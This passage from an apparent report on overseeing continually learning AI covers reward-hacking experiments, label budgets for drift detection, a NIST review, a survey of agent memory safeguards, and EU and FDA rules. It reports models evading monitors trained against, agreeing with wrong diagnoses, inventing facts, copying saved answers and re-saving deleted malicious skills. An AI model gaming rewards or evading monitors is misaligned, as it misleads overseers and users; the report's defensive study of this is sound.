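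*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a sharper contrast, using monitors that also read the model's internal activity. When researchers built the monitor's signal directly into the quantity that training minimises, the monitors raised no alarms by the end, even on a fixed set of known hacks. Because the text of those hacks hadn't changed, the difference must have come from the model's internal activity. When the signal only adjusted the reward, the monitors still flagged nearly all of the same hacks. However, Wong and colleagues saw evasion with ordinary reward penalties, so using the signal only in the reward seems less damaging to a monitor but not reliably safe.

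Wong and colleagues reduced hacking by using more sensitive monitors, easier problems and either a stronger language model or, for probes, dropped attempts. In a medical task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task, where the model could invent facts, they worked with a language-model monitor but barely helped with a probe. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs hacked on hard programming problems, compared with 60% on easy ones.

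These experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. No method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. The findings suggest that an operator who keeps training a deployed system against one monitor needs a different source of evidence to check the result.

### What labels cost

True labels avoid most of these problems, but someone has to produce them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also warns against leaving the labeling to language models, because they make some of the same errors.

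Suppose an operator knows that the assistant's accuracy was 90% at release and wants to detect a fall to 85%. A one-time test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall requires about 250 labelled cases. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, testing each release separately would require about 1,200 labels a day, or 200 hours of work if each label takes ten minutes.

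That figure doesn't yet allow for repeated testing. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per release, the operator would get one about every four days even if nothing went wrong. Reducing that to about one a year takes roughly 650 labels per release, or 3,100 a day. Detecting a smaller decline, such as a fall from 90% to 89%, takes far more labels, about 5,700 even with the original 5% false-alarm rate.

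The operator could instead spread 250 labels over a week, at about 36 a day. This is manageable, but a drop in accuracy early in the week may go unnoticed for days, and any of about 34 releases could have caused it. Spreading the labels is still better than comparing each release only with the one before. The baseline has to stay fixed because if every release lost a tenth of a point, no single comparison would show much, yet accuracy would fall by five points in about ten days.

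*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) derives how long detection must take when labels are limited. Part of the delay comes from gathering evidence, which takes roughly the logarithm of a strictness setting divided by the KL divergence between the new error rate and the allowed one. If the operator allows 10% errors and limits the chance of a false alarm in the first m cases to m in 1,000, detecting a rise to 15% takes about 560 cases, even with a label for every case. Detecting a rise to 30% takes about 45. Monitoring by labels is therefore much better at catching a sudden failure than a slow drift.

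The other part is the wait for the next label. An operator who labels one case in 100 may have to wait 99 cases after a change before getting any evidence of it. Cao proves that no schedule based only on past labels can avoid a delay of this order. Labelling more cases when the inputs look unusual can avoid it, but only if the harmful change comes with unusual inputs. A loop that learns to exploit its judge can go wrong while users keep sending the same requests. This method can also waste labels. After harmless changes in the inputs, it requested a label for almost every case.

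Rare failures take the most checking to find. If one report in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, an operator has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen reports to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Practices that the evidence supports

An operator should keep two sets of human-labelled cases that the loop can't read or train on. A fixed set shows whether the judge has changed, as in Li's experiments. A fresh random sample of live outputs shows whether the system is exploiting a judge that hasn't changed. Blocking read access matters because the agents in Wahi's contract tests found saved answers and copied them.

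A second judge, preferably from a different developer, can help decide which outputs people should check. Its verdict should stay out of the reward, because Wong and colleagues found that models learn to evade the monitors they train against. People should also check some of the outputs that both judges approved, since the judges kept out of training lost accuracy too.

Averages can hide a decline on some requests, so the operator should also track individual cases. Li's pooled monitor missed a decline confined to one topic, and Lin and colleagues found questions that a model had stopped answering correctly while its average score rose. After each update, the operator can rerun the same set of past requests and record which answers changed. Those changed answers are good candidates for labeling.

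An advantage of limiting optimization is that it doesn't depend on detection. An operator can cap the number of drafts per request, the size of each update, and the number of updates between human checks. In the robot experiment described earlier, a safety filter let through more unsafe movements when the search had more options. The cap on drafts should not exceed the largest number at which the operator has measured true quality.

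Finally, the operator needs saved versions that go back further than the latest alarm. In Zhang and colleagues' language-model test, the alarm came about 300 steps after the questions changed. If an alarm came a week late and a new version was released every five hours, about 34 versions could contain the fault, so restoring yesterday's would not help. The version to restore is the last one that passed a check against human labels. For an agent with a memory, the backup must include the memory as well as the weights, or the restored model will keep following lessons the faulty one stored.

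## What official reviews, surveys and rules ask of systems that keep learning

Operators of most of the systems described so far can decide for themselves whether to collect fresh human labels or keep old versions. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have rules for systems that change after release, but the EU's cover only high-risk uses and the FDA's only medical devices. Other operators have to rely mainly on reviews of current practice, which are better at listing problems than at offering solutions.

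### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a review by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). The review draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues put total attendance at more than 250, although their figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. They sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

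| Category | What it asks | Example for the council's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are its loss figures still right? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does it finish reports on time? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Can staff tell which figures are doubtful? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Can an outsider's requests change its behaviour? |
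| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does it handle customers' data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do many towns now dig up the wrong pipes? |

Several of the gaps matter especially for a system that keeps changing. Participants lacked agreed baselines for comparison and thresholds for deciding when a change needs action. They often had no ground truth for live work and found drift hard to detect. They also disagreed about how often to check, and one asked whether "continuous" really meant continuous.

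Another participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift, a question Rao and colleagues record but don't answer. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, models learned to evade monitors whose verdicts affected their reward, which suggests part of an answer.

The review lists human-AI feedback loops as under-researched, but it mostly treats them as something to encourage. For example, participants wanted to know how to use the latest customer feedback in fine-tuning. They also brought up Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. But the review doesn't examine what happens when a system trains on the feedback and learns to exploit it, as Meta's chatbot did with heart reactions.

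The review is a useful record of what practitioners found difficult in 2025, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is or set a standard for operators.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Chen and colleagues cover the missing subject more directly in their October 2026 survey, which draws on a pool of 683 papers. They classify a lasting change by where the agent stores it and what the agent does to it. The agent can store a change in prompts, long-term memory, searchable collections, tools, skills, workflows, outside files or the model itself. It can add, abstract, activate, modify, forget, propagate (copy to other agents or contexts) or migrate the information (move it to a place where it has a different role).

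Suppose the judge marks down one water report for giving a range instead of an exact figure. The assistant saves the comment to its memory, then turns it into a rule that reports should always give exact figures. The rule becomes part of a workflow that every later report has to follow, and other agents copy the workflow. Thousands of reports must now follow a rule based on a comment about one report, even though nobody wrote anything malicious. Checking only the original comment would not reveal the problem.

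The survey grades 12 groups of studies by what they tested. The table counts the groups in each grade.

| What the studies tested | Directly | Partly | Hardly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether stored information influences later behaviour | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether visible harm follows | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether a safeguard contains the harm | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Whether the operator can restore an earlier state | 0 | 2 | 10 |
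| Whether deletion removes the influence | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Whether a user can challenge what the agent stored | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Chen and colleagues chose these groups, so the counts don't cover the whole field, but they show how much more evidence there is about causing and blocking harm than about repairing it.

Some of the tested safeguards work well. In one study, labelling each stored claim with its permitted uses cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 test pairs, with almost no effect on permitted tasks. Other safeguards have drawbacks that are easy to miss in a headline result. The skill checks tested by Mao and colleagues barely affected harmless work during learning, but according to the survey, success on tasks in later sessions fell from 53.3% to 40.7%, apparently because the checks had removed some useful lessons along with the dangerous ones.

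Deleting records or skills from an agent does not always remove their effects. In one experiment, 80% of attacks that worked through a learned skill still worked after the records the skill came from were deleted. In another, researchers removed eight malicious skills they had planted. By the fifth round, an agent built on Qwen3 was still writing and saving copies of them in 68% of tasks, though agents built on two other models stopped immediately.

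Chen and colleagues recommend letting an agent resume learning after a repair and then testing it again, because a clean result right after the repair doesn't show that the problem won't return. They also recommend recording which version of the judge approved each change. Otherwise, a higher score could just mean that the judge has become more lenient. According to the survey, no one yet knows how often agents drift without an attacker.

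### The European Union's rules on continued learning

The European Union's AI Act (2024), a general law on AI, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used in fields such as employment and education, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

These duties would almost certainly not apply to the council's assistant. The Act lists safety components in the supply of water as high-risk, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that software meant only for user assistance or service efficiency has no safety function. Software that controls pumps to keep drinking water safe would have one. Coding assistants such as Cursor's and most video recommendation systems also fall outside the high-risk list, so these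 duties don't apply to most of the live loops described earlier.

Article 15(4) explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. The provider must also take measures against any loops that remain.

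Under Article 43(4), a changed system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements, if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must describe changes to both the system and its performance, and explain how the system will stay compliant. The 2026 amendments rewrote paragraph 3 of this article but did not change paragraph 4.

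Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to monitor a system after release by collecting and analysing performance data throughout its lifetime, and to use that data to evaluate whether the system still complies. The Act's introductory text calls this monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The amendments moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance that includes a template. If it publishes on that date, the first group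 of providers will have three months to use the template before their duties apply.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

A US maker of medical devices must normally make a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes.

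The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- A description of each planned modification, including whether software or people will carry it out and whether every device will receive the same version.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modification, including the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must reach, and how users will learn of the change.
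- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, alone and combined with the others.

Suppose a maker sells software that flags urgent chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain the software on images from new scanner models, and to release the new version only if it catches at least 92% of urgent cases and wrongly flags no more than 10% of the rest. The maker can then release a passing version without asking the FDA again. The plan wouldn't cover changing the software to detect fractures as well.

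This is much narrower than the loops described earlier. The guidance recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can test, whereas open-ended adaptation keeps any behaviour that raises a score, including behaviour nobody listed. Because the guidance allows automatic updates, the main obstacle is describing the changes in advance and testing each one, not the lack of human approval.

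### One system, updated every night

Suppose the X-ray software also drafts a note for the radiologist. A judge model trained on radiologists' past ratings scores each day's notes and flags, and the software updates its weights every night to raise those scores. In the EU, the software would probably count as high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess most software of this kind.

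| Subject | What is clear | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops (EU) | The maker must design against them and deal with those that remain | Whether a note that is merely overconfident counts as a "biased" output |
| Accuracy (EU) | The maker must state the accuracy level and how it was measured | How soon a nightly change must lead to a new statement |
| New assessment (EU) | An unplanned change that affects compliance requires one | How precisely a plan must describe nightly updates |
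| Monitoring (EU) | It must continue for the system's whole life | How many human labels it needs, and how often |
| Planned changes (US) | Changes outside the authorised plan may need a new submission | Whether the FDA would authorise training on a learned judge |

The nightly loop feeds the software's own notes back into training, which is close to what Article 15(4) describes. Those notes could also count as "biased", because a judge that overrates confident notes would push them all in one direction. A cautious maker would assume that the duty applies. It probably doesn't apply to best-of-n with fixed weights, where the system doesn't continue to learn, but the Act's general requirements for accuracy and robustness would still apply.

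The planning requirement is harder to interpret, and the Act doesn't settle whether to read it strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, the maker would have to state which behaviours will change, but nobody can know that without knowing what the judge will end up rewarding. On a looser reading, the maker could describe the training procedure and set limits that performance must stay within. The looser reading seems better, because under the strict one the exemption would cover hardly any system that really learns.

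Even generous limits apply only to the properties they cover. If the plan covers missed urgent cases but not the wording of the notes, the notes could become so confident that radiologists stop checking them. This change might require a new assessment, because it was not in the plan and could affect compliance with the Act's human oversight requirement, but the maker would first have to notice it. The limits also need a fixed baseline, in this case the version originally assessed.

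Nightly testing is also demanding. Even with 250 fresh labelled scans a night, the simple test from the previous section would miss some real declines and raise about 18 false alarms a year. A maker could avoid much of this difficulty by training every night but releasing a new version only every few months, after a large test against radiologists' findings. This would fit both sets of rules better, but the released system would improve more slowly.

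If the software stops complying, EU rules require the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider has saved earlier versions of a model, restoring one may be enough. An agent that has also stored lessons and copied them elsewhere is harder to repair, and the survey found little research on whether such repairs work.

### When only memory or prompts change

Changes to memory or prompts can count as changes to the system under both EU and FDA rules. The EU's definition of a substantial modification refers to a change to an "AI system", not to its weights, and depends on whether the change affects compliance or purpose. The FDA asks whether a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, wherever that change is stored. This makes sense because, in the memory experiments, stored strategies sharply reduced an agent's refusals while its weights stayed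 fixed.

A new standing prompt is easier to deal with when it comes from the maker. If the maker instructs the X-ray software to flag only high-confidence cases, the change could cause as many missed emergencies as a bad weight update, and the maker should assess it as it would a weight update. If a hospital rewrites the prompt and the result is a substantial modification, the hospital takes on the provider's duties under the EU's rules.

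The AI Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is less clear whether the term covers memory that the agent writes for itself. The Act's introductory text describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, and an agent that follows lessons from past cases does this. Looking up a patient's previous scan is different, because the scan is another input for that patient. A stored rule that small shadows in older patients are usually harmless would affect later patients, so it belongs with the changes that the maker has to plan for and test.
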